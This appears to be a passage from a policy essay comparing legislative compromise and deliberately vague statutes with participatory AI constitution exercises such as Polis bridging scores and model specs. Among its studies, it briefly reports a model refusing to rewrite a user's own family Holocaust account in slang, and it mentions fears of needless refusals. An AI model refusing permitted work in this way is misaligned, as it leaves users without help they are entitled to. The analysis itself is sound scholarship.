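They also suggest that large deals can be easier to reach than small ones, because people will give up something important if they see their opponents doing the same. Their evidence is thin. They quote the chairmen of a 2010 commission on the US national debt, who found that tougher proposals won over more members. But the commission's plan got 11 of 18 votes, three short of the 14 it needed to go to Congress.

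Compromises are also easy to attack. The text looks confused when judged by any single moral theory, and each side suspects it could have got more. Gutmann and Thompson cite polling that found people less open to compromise on the issues they care about most, where consensus is hardest to find.

### Germany's abortion law

Before Germany reunited in 1990, East Germany provided abortion on demand in the first three months, at public expense. In West Germany, a woman needed a doctor to confirm that she had one of a few legally accepted reasons. Herkamp writes in *Second Abortion Decision* that the reunification treaty let each half of the country keep its own law until 1992.

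In 1992, Germany's parliament passed a law for the whole country that made abortion in the first twelve weeks "not illegal" if the woman had received counselling. Bavaria and 249 members of parliament challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck down its main provisions. The court held that the unborn have a right to life that the state must protect even against the mother, so the law had to treat abortion as fundamentally wrong throughout pregnancy (BVerfG, 1993). But it allowed parliament to rely on counselling instead of punishment in the early months.

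In June 1995 the conservatives (CDU/CSU), Social Democrats (SPD) and liberals (FDP) agreed on a new text, after a final session that ended at half past four on a Monday morning. GHDI's *Abortion in Unified Germany (1995)* prints it in English. Abortion remains a crime, and anyone who performs one can face up to three years in prison. However, nobody commits the offence if:

- the woman requests the abortion and shows a certificate of counselling from at least three days earlier
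- a doctor performs it
- no more than twelve weeks have passed since conception.

Abortions after rape or to protect the woman's life or health are fully lawful. Public health insurance can't cover an early abortion that is unlawful but unpunished, although the state pays for it if the woman has a low income.

The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 13/47* (1995), the official record of the debate, shows how far apart the parties still were. Maria Eichhorn, who negotiated for the conservatives, told parliament that abortion was a wrong and would remain one. Inge Wettig-Danielmeier of the SPD said her party still thought unborn life was safest in the hands of the women concerned, and that criminal law couldn't protect it. She would have preferred voluntary counselling but said her party could live with the terms.

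| | Conservatives | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | Abortion stays unlawful, and counsellors must encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy | The woman decides, and nobody has to approve her reasons |
| Accepted | No punishment in the first twelve weeks after counselling | Compulsory counselling with a stated aim of protecting unborn life |

The text is as untidy as Gutmann and Thompson would predict. Counsellors must encourage the woman to have the child and also leave the decision open. In the newspaper report *German MPs end deadlock on abortion law*, Crawshaw (1995) traced this contradiction to the court's judgment and wrote that few people were thrilled with the result. But parliament passed the law by 486 to 145, and it was still in force almost thirty years later, when Wörner (2024) wrote that it had recently come under scrutiny again.

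### How the compromise would score

If participants in a Polis exercise had voted on the principles behind the law, "Abortion is always wrong" and "The woman should decide" would each have won support from only one side. Both would probably have failed, as the opposing statements on individual liberty and the common good did in Anthropic's exercise.

During the debate, members of both main parties applauded when Eichhorn said that the right to a kindergarten place must become a reality. A bridging score would pick out statements like that. Finding them is worthwhile, but it wouldn't settle when a woman may have an abortion.

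The whole law would have scored better than either principle. Its roll call allows a rough test if parties stand in for opinion groups. Of the 652 members who took part, 74.5% voted in favour and 21 abstained. GAC would treat the abstentions as passes.

| How the parties are grouped | Agreement in each group | GAC |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, Greens and PDS against CDU/CSU and FDP | about 76% and 73% | about 0.55 |
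| The three negotiating parties against the Greens and PDS | 84% and 0% | about 0.01 |

The PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, had proposed its own bill, as had the Greens, and no member of either party voted for the compromise. Seventy-five conservatives also voted against it, including the minister for women and families, who thought it protected the unborn too little. Because it had opponents on both the left and the right, the law falls short of the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's exercise under either grouping.

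The roll call probably also overstates how much the politicians agreed with the law. Unlike most Polis participants, they knew what would happen if it failed, and their leaders had negotiated the text.

A low score would still have been accurate in one respect, since a quarter of the members didn't support the law. Whether that should keep the law from becoming the rule depends on what would happen without it.

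### What happens if nobody agrees

The default outcome is what holds if people reach no agreement. It explains how a text can be acceptable to both sides and still score badly. Suppose two sides value four outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to side A | Value to side B |
|---|---|---|
| A's preferred rule | 10 | −10 |
| B's preferred rule | −10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |
| Default | 0 | 0 |

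Someone on side A will reject the compromise if they compare it with their own preferred rule, because 3 is less than 10, but will accept it if they compare it with the default. Legislators usually have to compare a compromise with the default. Asking people only whether they agree with a statement encourages them to compare it with the rule they prefer.

The default also determines which side can wait for a better offer. If the default were worth 5 to side A, A would turn down the compromise and B would have to offer more. In legislatures, existing law normally stands if members deadlock, so the side that prefers existing law has more bargaining power. Gutmann and Thompson add that inaction can also bring large changes. In 2011, for example, if Congress had failed to agree on the US debt limit, the government might have been unable to pay its debts.

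In Germany the default changed. The old eastern and western laws stayed in force while the court considered the 1992 law. From June 1993, the court's own interim rules applied until parliament passed a new law. Those rules exempted early abortions from punishment if the woman had received counselling, and parliament copied their central passage on counselling word for word.

A conservative who voted against the 1995 law was therefore not voting for a stricter one. Eichhorn made this point when she asked her colleagues whether rejecting the bill would really protect unborn life better. The law is also weaker evidence of what legislators can settle by themselves, because the court had ruled out the more liberal option and put most of the compromise into effect two years earlier. That left the parties to bargain mainly over details such as payment.

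When participants in an AI exercise reach no agreement, the developer's existing rules normally stay in place. If those rules don't cover the question, the answer depends on what the model learned in training. Anthropic left conflicts between the public's principles to the model, and OpenAI set its participants' disagreements aside for later research. Declining to discuss a disputed topic also favors one side, because that side wanted the model to decline.

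Participants usually don't know which of these will happen, but the developer does. If the developer likes its own rule, it loses nothing when the groups fail to agree.

Organisers could announce the default before the vote, for example that the AI will refuse every request to argue for one side if no rule on political persuasion reaches the threshold. But whoever sets the default can steer the result, since people would accept almost any rule to avoid a harsh enough default.

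### Rules for people who still disagree

Legislatures have several ways to settle a dispute without resolving the disagreement behind it. German abortion law provides an example of each.

| Device | In Germany | Possible version for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The exemption after counselling ends at twelve weeks | It stops arguing for one side in the month before an election |
| Exemption for conscience | Medical staff may refuse to take part, except in an emergency | Organisations that run the model can switch off a disputed feature |
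| Regional variation | East and West kept separate laws after 1990 | Rules differ between countries |
| Expiry date | That arrangement was due to end in 1992 | A rule lapses after a year unless a new exercise renews it |
| A vote that can be reversed | Parliament repealed the ban on advertising abortions in 2022 | The losing group can demand a new vote |

Lawmakers can also choose words vague enough for each side to read in its own way.

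A time limit is often the easiest of these to negotiate, because it turns a yes-or-no question into a number. Someone who wants no limit and someone who wants a complete ban can both move towards twelve weeks. The number is hard to defend on principle, since neither side thinks anything morally decisive happens on the last day of the twelfth week.

Exemptions and regional variation let more people live by their own convictions, but they may burden others. If most doctors in a region refuse to perform abortions, women there have to travel. Separate laws for East and West wouldn't have satisfied someone who thinks abortion kills a child wherever it happens. Similarly, letting each user choose a setting works for a chatbot's political opinions but not for whether it helps harass someone else.

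The chance to reverse a decision gives the losing side a reason to keep taking part. In 1974 parliament passed an abortion law that, by Crawshaw's account, was not very different from the 1995 one. The constitutional court struck it down, and its supporters waited twenty years for a similar one. The 2022 repeal went further in the same direction. GFF, a German civil rights organisation that had campaigned for the repeal, said it would let doctors publish full information about methods and costs.

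An AI exercise could use any of these devices, and an expiry date would be especially easy to include because developers already revise their models often. But people who rate single statements rarely propose such arrangements, so someone would have to draft them. Reversal would also require a further vote that the developer couldn't decline to hold.

### Uber and same-sex marriage in Taiwan

Taiwan used Polis on the well-known dispute over Uber in a 2015 consultation, where both opinion groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Small and colleagues call the Taiwanese programme, vTaiwan, the most consequential use of Polis in government decisions up to that time. Taiwan settled another dispute through a court, a referendum and a statute.

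The government followed up in 2016 with a new category of app-based taxi, which didn't have to be painted yellow but needed licensed drivers and couldn't undercut ordinary fares. The conflict with Uber continued, and the company suspended its service in February 2017 after the government raised its fines. Uber returned two months later by working with licensed car-rental firms. The state's power to impose fines helped make the company follow the acceptable terms that Polis had helped identify.

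Taiwan handled same-sex marriage differently. In May 2017 its constitutional court ruled that excluding same-sex couples from marriage violated their freedom to marry and their right to equality. The court gave the legislature two years to change the law. If it didn't, same-sex couples could register their marriages under the existing law.

In November 2018, about 72% of voters in a referendum supported limiting marriage in the Civil Code to a man and a woman. On a separate question, about 61% supported protecting same-sex couples in some other way. The legislature passed a separate statute in May 2019, a week before the deadline. It let same-sex couples register as married without changing the Civil Code's definition, but at first gave them fewer adoption rights than other couples.

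The default mattered here as well. If opponents had blocked the statute, same-sex couples could have married anyway, under the law the referendum had tried to protect. So legislators who disliked same-sex marriage could still prefer the separate statute.

The rule that couples obtained in 2019 would almost certainly have failed under a bridging score, though something weaker, such as hospital visiting rights, might have passed. Uber's case was easier because both groups wanted some of the same things and regulators could adjust fares, insurance and licences separately. State recognition of a marriage leaves much less room for adjustment.

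These two disputes can't show that bridging fails on moral questions in general, because nobody tried the same procedure on both and they differ in almost every other way too. One concerned a company's business, and the other concerned the legal status of a minority and many voters' religious beliefs. Taiwanese officials didn't reserve Polis for commercial questions, since they also used it for corporal punishment and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Even the marriage dispute ended partly in compromise, once a court had ruled out doing nothing.

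### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Probably the hardest test of bridging so far took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to look for statements that Israelis and Palestinians could jointly support.

The participants were divided into three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each side first held a separate dialogue. The Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and theirs was the more powerful side. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue. Participants wrote and rated statements, a bridging score was used to select the promising ones, and a language model combined these into clearer texts. Reviewers from each side checked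 the wording before everyone voted on the final versions.

In the separate dialogues, participants named "red lines", meaning what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves. The two sides' answers were surprisingly compatible. For instance, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians as one of their own red lines.

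One red line for Israeli participants was any justification of the attack of October 7th, 2023, and some people worried that this would stop anyone from discussing why it had happened. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators talked and decided that explaining the attack's causes would not cross the line, but calling it morally right would. Participants could then use this distinction on other difficult subjects. The distinction came from people talking to each other, and ranking existing statements could not have produced it.

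The shared dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. The table shows half of them.

| Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|
| Both peoples have a right to self-determination | 96% |
| Create an international coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
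| End the occupation and the expansion of settlements | 84% |

Some of these statements are substantial. Many Israelis would reject the last one, which had the lowest agreement of the ten. When participants ranked the statements, they put the ceasefire and hostage release well ahead of the other four demands. It scored 0.88 on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and none of the others scored above 0.33. This preference would not be visible from agreement rates alone, because all five demands had between 90% and 94% agreement.

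The peacebuilders chose to take part, and Konya and colleagues say that the results don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much the bridging score contributed, and they published only selected results to avoid inflaming the conflict. No published statement settles a border, the status of Jerusalem or the return of refugees, although the organisers had picked topics that the network could use in its campaigns.

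For a future exercise, they propose recruiting varied participants online and then putting the final statements to a representative sample by telephone and in person. This would test whether agreement among peacebuilders extends to the wider public. The same check would be useful for AI exercises, where volunteers may also be unusually willing to agree.

### How often opposed raters agree

Community Notes provides evidence on a far larger scale, from people who didn't sign up to make peace. Using X's public data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes:

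| Status | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Rated helpful, so X shows the note | 7.9% |
| Needs more ratings | 88.1% |
| Rated not helpful | 4.0% |

The 88% of notes in this category include both notes that divided raters and notes that hardly anyone rated, so the figure doesn't measure how often raters disagreed. The dataset contains 126.9 million ratings, or about 69 per note, but the average doesn't show how many notes received only a few. Many lacked ratings, as the figures for Greek notes suggested. Some notes are also poor or unnecessary and don't deserve to appear.

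About 60% of all ratings on X's Community Notes were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes reached "helpful" status. Part of the gap must come from notes that one side liked and the other didn't, since the score is designed to hold those back. By default, X leaves the post without a note. A misleading post that favors one side can therefore remain uncorrected if its supporters refuse to rate the correction as helpful.

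This caution may be reasonable for a fact-checking system, because a biased note could do more harm than a missing one. It is less useful in an AI constitution, because a chatbot has to respond in some way to every request, including those people can't agree on.

### Does the software hide conflict?

Some critics think that looking for consensus in this way is fundamentally mistaken. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". In Connor's view, consensus used to be something people achieved by talking, and software developers have turned it into a pattern that a computer finds in votes. Connor also argues that the results are acceptable and generic, and that they draw attention away from real conflicts over power and resources.

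Her best example is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His group dropped Polis after one trial. The software reported consensus on several statements, but he saw no connection between them and couldn't tell what the group had agreed on. He thinks consensus requires people to discuss things in person.

This is one organiser's experience, and the rest of Connor's case relies mainly on media coverage and on how the developers talk about their software. She didn't measure whether participants came away with a false impression of agreement. But the organiser's complaint is consistent with Polis scoring each statement separately, because the popular statements together may not form a position that anyone holds.

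The reply is that Polis also maps disagreement. Small and colleagues describe displays that show divisive statements beside the agreed ones, and a measure of how typical a statement is of each group:

representativeness = estimated agreement inside the group / estimated agreement outside it

Suppose 72 of 80 people in one group agree with "The woman should decide", as do 20 of the 120 people outside it. With Polis's usual correction for small numbers, the estimated rates of agreement are 73/82 and 21/122, so people in the group are about five times as likely to agree. An organiser who saw these figures would know where the conflict was. Small and colleagues also describe the result as a map for later processes to use, which is a more modest claim than saying it settles the conflict.

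The reply holds for organisers who use the whole map. Anthropic's exercise kept only the top-scoring statements, so the divisive ones never reached the model. Connor's criticism applies to that way of using the software, even if it is too harsh on the software in general. Organisers could instead take the most divisive statements to a smaller group with the time and authority to negotiate, and tell its members what rule the model will follow if they cannot agree.

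## Bland principles and deliberately vague statutes

People who can't agree on a rule can often still agree on vague wording. Lawmakers sometimes write vague text on purpose for this reason, and a bridging score can favour it without anyone intending that.

A text that everyone accepts can fail to settle a dispute in three ways. It is bland if nobody would defend the opposite, vague if people can't tell where it stops applying, and ambiguous if it has rival meanings that lead to different answers. Each fault has a simple test, which we can try on the principle "Choose the response that is most respectful".

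- **Bland:** Reverse it. Nobody wants the least respectful response, so the principle is bland. "The AI should argue for a side when asked" isn't, because many people would defend the opposite.
- **Vague:** Look for borderline cases. Suppose a user asks what the AI thinks of a bad poem. Most people would find it disrespectful to call the user talentless, but not to point out a weak rhyme. They would disagree about "This poem isn't worth revising", even if they all mean the same thing by respect.
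- **Ambiguous:** Look for rival meanings. If a user asks for a joke about a religion, respect for the user favours writing it and respect for believers favours refusing. A better definition of politeness wouldn't help, because someone has to choose whom the AI should respect.

The faults can also occur separately. "The AI must not give a user's home address to strangers" is bland but fairly clear. "The AI should answer in the user's language" is ambiguous, since it could mean the language of the message or the user's first language, but neither meaning is very vague. Legal writers often use "ambiguity" for both ambiguity and vagueness. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) does the same, and criticises principles from Anthropic's public exercise, such as "Choose the response that is most acceptable", for giving no clear guidance.

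### Why lawmakers choose unclear words

Unclear wording can help a bill pass. Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with multiple personality disorders*, explain that legislators with opposing aims can vote for the same unclear clause and each claim to have won. Both claims stay believable as long as courts disagree about what the clause means.

Their example is a 1995 law meant to discourage weak lawsuits over securities fraud. Investors who sue must state facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind. Key negotiators represented opposed interest groups and gave inconsistent explanations of this phrase. Deliberate vagueness works only if judges can't predictably find one meaning in the text, so drafters have a reason to choose wording that judges' methods of interpretation don't resolve. Judges may not mind, because unclear statutes give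 them more discretion.

Nourse and Schacter (2002), in *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, interviewed people involved in drafting bills for the US Senate Judiciary Committee and concluded that courts prize clear text, while legislators care more about acting and reaching agreement. In a survey of 137 congressional staffers, Gluck and Bressman (2013) found that 99% cited the need for consensus as a reason for unclear statutes. But 93% also cited the complexity of the issue, 92% a lack of time and 91% a wish to leave decisions to government agencies. An unclear clause therefore does not always result from a deal.

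Lawmakers may also leave too much unclear because the burden falls on other people. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, argues that it falls partly on courts, litigants and everyone who has to guess what the law requires.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a different kind of agreement, in which people settle a particular case without agreeing on the reasons. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies this idea to AI. For example, one person may think a chatbot shouldn't forge a doctor's note because lying is wrong, and another because employers would stop trusting real notes. By contrast, two people who both support "be respectful" may disagree about how the chatbot should handle the poem or the joke.

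### "Business necessity" in the Civil Rights Act of 1991

American law forbids some employment practices that hurt a protected group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend this. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could defend such a practice by proving "business necessity". The Court made this defence easier in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). According to the reference article *Antidiscrimination Legislation*, employers then needed only a "reasonable business justification", and the burden of proof moved to employees.

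Civil rights groups wanted Congress to restore the older rule. Opponents argued that a strict rule would push employers to hire by quota to avoid lawsuits. Selmi (2012), who worked for a civil rights group at the time, recalls that senators couldn't agree on whether *Wards Cove* had changed the law. Interest groups wrote rival memoranda on the question, hoping to influence how courts would read the new statute. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the first bill in 1990 because of its disparate impact provision.

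The 1991 Act put the burden of proof back on employers, who must now show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress didn't define these terms. It said it was adopting the concepts from *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*, and it restricted courts' use of the congressional debates to interpret them. But the earlier decisions described the test differently, so each side could find support in them. A 1977 decision asked whether a practice was "necessary to safe and efficient job performance", while a footnote from 1979 seemed to approve practices that significantly served an employer's goals without being necessary.

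A dispute over a running test in Philadelphia shows what courts did with this wording. The city's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Between 1991 and 1996, 643 of 1,080 men passed (60%), compared with 10 of 83 women (12%). Five women who had failed the test sued, as did the US government. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* reports that experienced officers had suggested a standard equivalent to 15 minutes and 40 seconds. Many serving officers had also failed the fitness test, and the authority had promoted and commended some of them.

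Judges read the same phrase in three ways:

| Who read it | What the employer had to show |
|---|---|
| Trial court | The test significantly serves a legitimate goal |
| Appeal court majority, 1999 | The cut-off measures the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully |
| Dissenting appeal judge | The standard depends on the context, including public safety |

The authority won in the trial court, but the appeal court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the stricter standard. The authority won again, and the appeal court upheld that result in 2002. The stricter reading didn't change the outcome for these women, but employers in the region learned from it what they would have to prove.

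Scholars also disagreed about the new provisions. Melissa Hart recalls in *From Wards Cove to Ricci* (2011) that people welcomed them as a victory for civil rights plaintiffs, but Runkel, in *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1994), read them as continuing the *Wards Cove* standard.

Other parts of the same Act were clear. According to Selmi, courts had little to interpret in the clauses on interest and lawyers' fees, and a clause on challenges to old settlements produced no significant litigation. But "business necessity" was the hardest issue and would have caused more lawsuits than these clauses however it was worded, so the comparison isn't a fair test of clear drafting.

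The Act as a whole may have changed how the Supreme Court behaved. By Selmi's count, employees won 29 of 43 employment discrimination cases between 1993 and 2010, compared with 10 of 22 between 1987 and 1991. But employers won the most important cases in the later period, and few of the 43 cases provide much evidence about this one phrase.

If the bill had failed, *Wards Cove* would have remained the law. Leaving the phrase undefined helped civil rights groups win a definite gain on the burden of proof in the same statute, along with jury trials and damages for victims of intentional discrimination.

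### Why bridging favours broad wording

A participant who dislikes any part of a statement has a reason to disagree with it. If a new detail adds a demand, everyone who accepts the longer statement should also accept the shorter one, but some people who accept the shorter one will reject the addition. Support therefore can't rise in any opinion group, and neither can the GAC score, which multiplies the groups' levels of support.

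Suppose two groups vote on a statement about respect that becomes more specific in three steps. The percentages are invented.

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be respectful. | 97% | 95% | 0.92 |
| The AI should be respectful about religion. | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| The AI should never make fun of a religion. | 75% | 50% | 0.38 |
| The AI should refuse to write jokes about a religion, even for a comedian. | 60% | 20% | 0.12 |

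The first two statements pass the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's exercise. The last one is specific enough to guide the model, but it falls far below the cut-off. The opposite rule, "The AI should write jokes about religion on request", might get 35% in group 1 and 75% in group 2, for a GAC of 0.26, which also fails. The constitution would then contain two principles about respect but no rule that settles how the model should respond to the comedian.

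Adding detail to a statement may raise its score. An exception narrows what the statement requires, so "The AI should never give medical advice, except in an emergency" could score higher than the same statement without the exception. Some people also reject broad statements because they fear how a developer will use them. Someone who supports "The AI should not help people make weapons" might oppose "The AI should be cautious" because they expect it to lead to needless refusals.

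Participants also rate each statement without seeing its drawbacks. Someone can agree that the AI should be respectful without learning how many jokes it would refuse as a result. They can also agree that it should be honest without being asked which principle should take priority when a user shares a bad poem.

This argument comes from how the score works, not from an experiment that varied the wording. Organisers could test it by randomly assigning participants to see a broad or a specific version of each statement and comparing the scores. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* also predicts, without data, that people who deliberate about principles will end up with "vague agreement over good-sounding concepts".

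Legislators who accept a vague clause usually know which dispute they are leaving open and what they got in return. In a Polis exercise, the scoring may filter out every specific answer even though no one decided to leave the question open.

### Who decides what the words mean

A well-known puzzle in legal theory, devised by the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, concerns a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but the Congressional Research Service (2018) asks whether it also covers a pushchair, a drone, an ambulance answering a call or a military truck mounted as a war memorial. Hart argued that words have a settled core of meaning surrounded by disputed cases, where a judge has to use discretion. Once a court has allowed the ambulance, the next judge can treat a fire engine the same way, and people can predict the result.

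Courts have other tools for unclear rules. He and colleagues list several:

- Judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to follow.
- When two provisions truly contradict each other, one traditional rule gives effect to neither.
- A higher court can correct a lower court's reading.
- Legislators can amend a statute if they dislike what judges have made of it.

Agencies also fill gaps in statutes by issuing detailed rules. For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide what the statute means, though they can consider the agency's view. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 58% of staffers said *Chevron* played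 a role in their drafting, so judges will now interpret some clauses that were written for agencies to interpret.

Training settles these questions differently. In one stage of constitutional AI, a model compares two responses using a principle chosen at random. It may choose gentle comments on the bad poem if the principle is "most respectful" and blunt ones if it is "most honest". Over many comparisons, the trained model learns a balance between the two that nobody chose. The developer's staff influence this balance through the prompts and settings they choose, but they don't have to publish a reason for each choice, and later judgements don't have to follow earlier ones.

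Developers can supply something like precedent by adding examples to their documents. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from OpenAI's Model Spec that tells the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. All five OpenAI models tested refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, and the paper argues that, by analogy with the tobacco example, they should have written it. The analogy is doubtful, because such an essay would make false medical claims and a business plan need not. In a legal dispute, a judge would rule on the analogy and explain the ruling, but only OpenAI can do that for the Model Spec.

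### How differently models read the same rule

He and colleagues measured how much a rule's interpretation depends on the model. They reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five openly available models then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

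On 20 of the 56 rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, one about universal equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, they failed in more than 85%. But unanimity is a demanding standard. Five judges who each independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time would fail to be unanimous about half the time.

The rewording probably also made disagreement more likely. Under Anthropic's original principles, a model chooses the better of two responses, so it doesn't have to decide how much respect is enough. Many of the rules also have little to do with ordinary conversations. If someone asks for a recipe, one model may require the response to mention equality in order to "clearly recognize" it, while another may accept any response that doesn't deny it. Training on irrelevant conversations could still teach the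 model something arbitrary, but this kind of disagreement is easier to fix than a dispute about what equality means.

Zhang and colleagues looked for harder cases. They took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and had models write requests that set pairs of them against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The answers differed substantially across most of the models in over 70,000 cases.

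Developers give their models different rules, so differences between companies' models don't show that the rules are unclear. The comparison of five OpenAI models is a more useful test of clarity. Three other models judged by majority vote whether the five models' answers followed the Model Spec.

| Requests | At least one answer flagged | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
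| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

A flag means the judges found an answer non-compliant or couldn't tell whether it complied. When five very different answers all get flagged, the Spec may contain rules that no answer can satisfy at once. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts between the rules to assume that users mean well and to avoid harm. But the models can also all be wrong, so each case needs checking.

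The three judging models often disagreed too. Each pair agreed on about 70% of answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis to share with friends. The model refused, saying that the account deserved respect. One judge accepted this as a reasonable objection on the user's behalf. Another thought the refusal broke the Spec, because users may ask the model to transform their own material.

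Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more. Greater agreement would make their behaviour more predictable, but it wouldn't show that their interpretation matched what participants intended.

### Making principles more exact

One remedy is to reword unclear rules until different readers agree. He and colleagues had one model judge conversations using twelve methods of legal interpretation, and measured disagreement as

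disagreement = −[p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)]

where p is the share of readings that find a response compliant. The score is 0 if all twelve agree, about 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. Another model then proposed new wordings.

| Original requirement | New requirement | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
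| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and reputation | Not infringe on them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked the new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first two changes turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something, which a recipe satisfies automatically, so the rule became clearer partly because it required less. He et al. accept that consistent readings may not match what the rule's writers wanted, so organisers who use this method should ask participants to approve the new wording.

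*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* proposes that participants decide cases as well as choose principles. When someone supports a principle, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the participant would mark the ones that match their understanding of it. People who support "be respectful" could then say whether the AI should write the religious joke and what it should say about the poem. Organisers could also look for cases that people decide the same way despite supporting different principles, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes.

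Kolt and colleagues note that researchers are already building collections of past decisions to guide AI systems. OpenAI's participants also judged concrete answers, but an exercise of this kind would attach the decisions to a principle that people had also approved. The method is limited because language models tend to produce typical examples, when borderline ones are more useful, and because someone has to decide which new requests resemble an old case. Cases also don't remove the underlying conflict. If 60% of one group and 20% of another want the AI to refuse the joke, organisers will know that the groups disagree about what "respectful" means, but they will still need a way to settle the disagreement.

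Participants could also rank the principles, much as a constitution ranks above ordinary law, but a fixed ranking is often too crude. An AI that always put honesty before respect might tell grieving users unwelcome truths they hadn't asked for, while one that always put respect first might praise users' poems regardless of quality. With three or more principles, majority preferences could also form a cycle, so that no ranking would match all of them.

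Asking about particular trade-offs would work better. A question like "Should the AI say that a poem is bad if the user asks for an honest opinion and seems upset?" makes people choose and shows them what they would give up either way. Anthropic's 75 public principles form 2,775 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Organisers could use tests like those of Zhang and colleagues to find the conflicts where models differ most, then ask participants about a few dozen of them.

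### The case for leaving a rule open

A vague statute can keep the peace between people who would never agree on a definition. They can argue about one case at a time, and losing one doesn't mean their whole outlook has been rejected. If Congress had insisted on defining "business necessity", it might not have passed a bill at all.

Open wording also leaves room to learn. A rule written in 2023 to stop a chatbot from repeating a user's phone number might not cover an AI agent that reads the user's email, but the principle "respect people's privacy" would. He and his colleagues accept that broad standards can suit an uncertain future, but argue that their value depends on institutions that guard against misreadings.

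Much of what people learn about a vague statute comes from how courts apply it. When American courts interpret a statute differently, each interpretation applies in only part of the country, and judges can compare the results before a higher court chooses. Losing parties know they have lost and can appeal. By contrast, a developer applies its model's interpretation of a principle to millions of users at once, and a user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether a principle required it or the model misapplied one.

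Leaving a principle open is therefore easier to defend if the developer settles who will interpret it. Congress left "business necessity" undefined, but it decided who had to prove it, and courts could apply it. An exercise could similarly keep "respectful" in the constitution, publish the disputed cases and the reasons for each decision, and ask participants a year later whether the model had applied the word as they meant it.

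## Interest-group capture and coordinated manipulation

The rival memoranda that interest groups wrote about "business necessity" were a form of lobbying. Lobbying is legal and often gives legislators information they need. It becomes capture when a group uses its resources, rather than its arguments, to get a rule that serves it at the public's expense. In a legislature, the resources that matter are money, access to the people who write the text, and expertise that legislators' staff lack.

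Because a participatory exercise has no committee chair to win over, an organised group that wants to change a bridging score needs accounts it controls, votes from people who will follow instructions, or recruits among the participants. Lobbyists usually have to register, but this kind of coordinated manipulation works only if it looks like ordinary participation.

### Why small groups organise more easily

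In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake usually organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

Suppose a bill would make five chatbot companies each pay $40 million for independent safety tests. The tests would be worth $3 to each of 100 million users. The companies would lose $200 million in total and the users would gain $300 million, so the bill would do more good than harm. But a campaign to defeat it would cost $10 million, and any one of the companies would save money by paying for the whole campaign itself.

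A user who gives $1 to the campaign for the bill spends a third of what the tests are worth to her, and her dollar almost certainly won't change the result. If the bill passes, she gets the tests whether or not she gave. She does best by leaving the work to others, and so does everyone else. Olson thought large groups overcome this mainly by compelling people to join or by offering members something extra, such as insurance through a trade union.

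People also give money and time to causes for other reasons, so the argument is better at explaining which groups organise easily than which groups win. The users also have an advantage the companies lack, because there are 100 million of them and many can vote.

### Whose preferences become law

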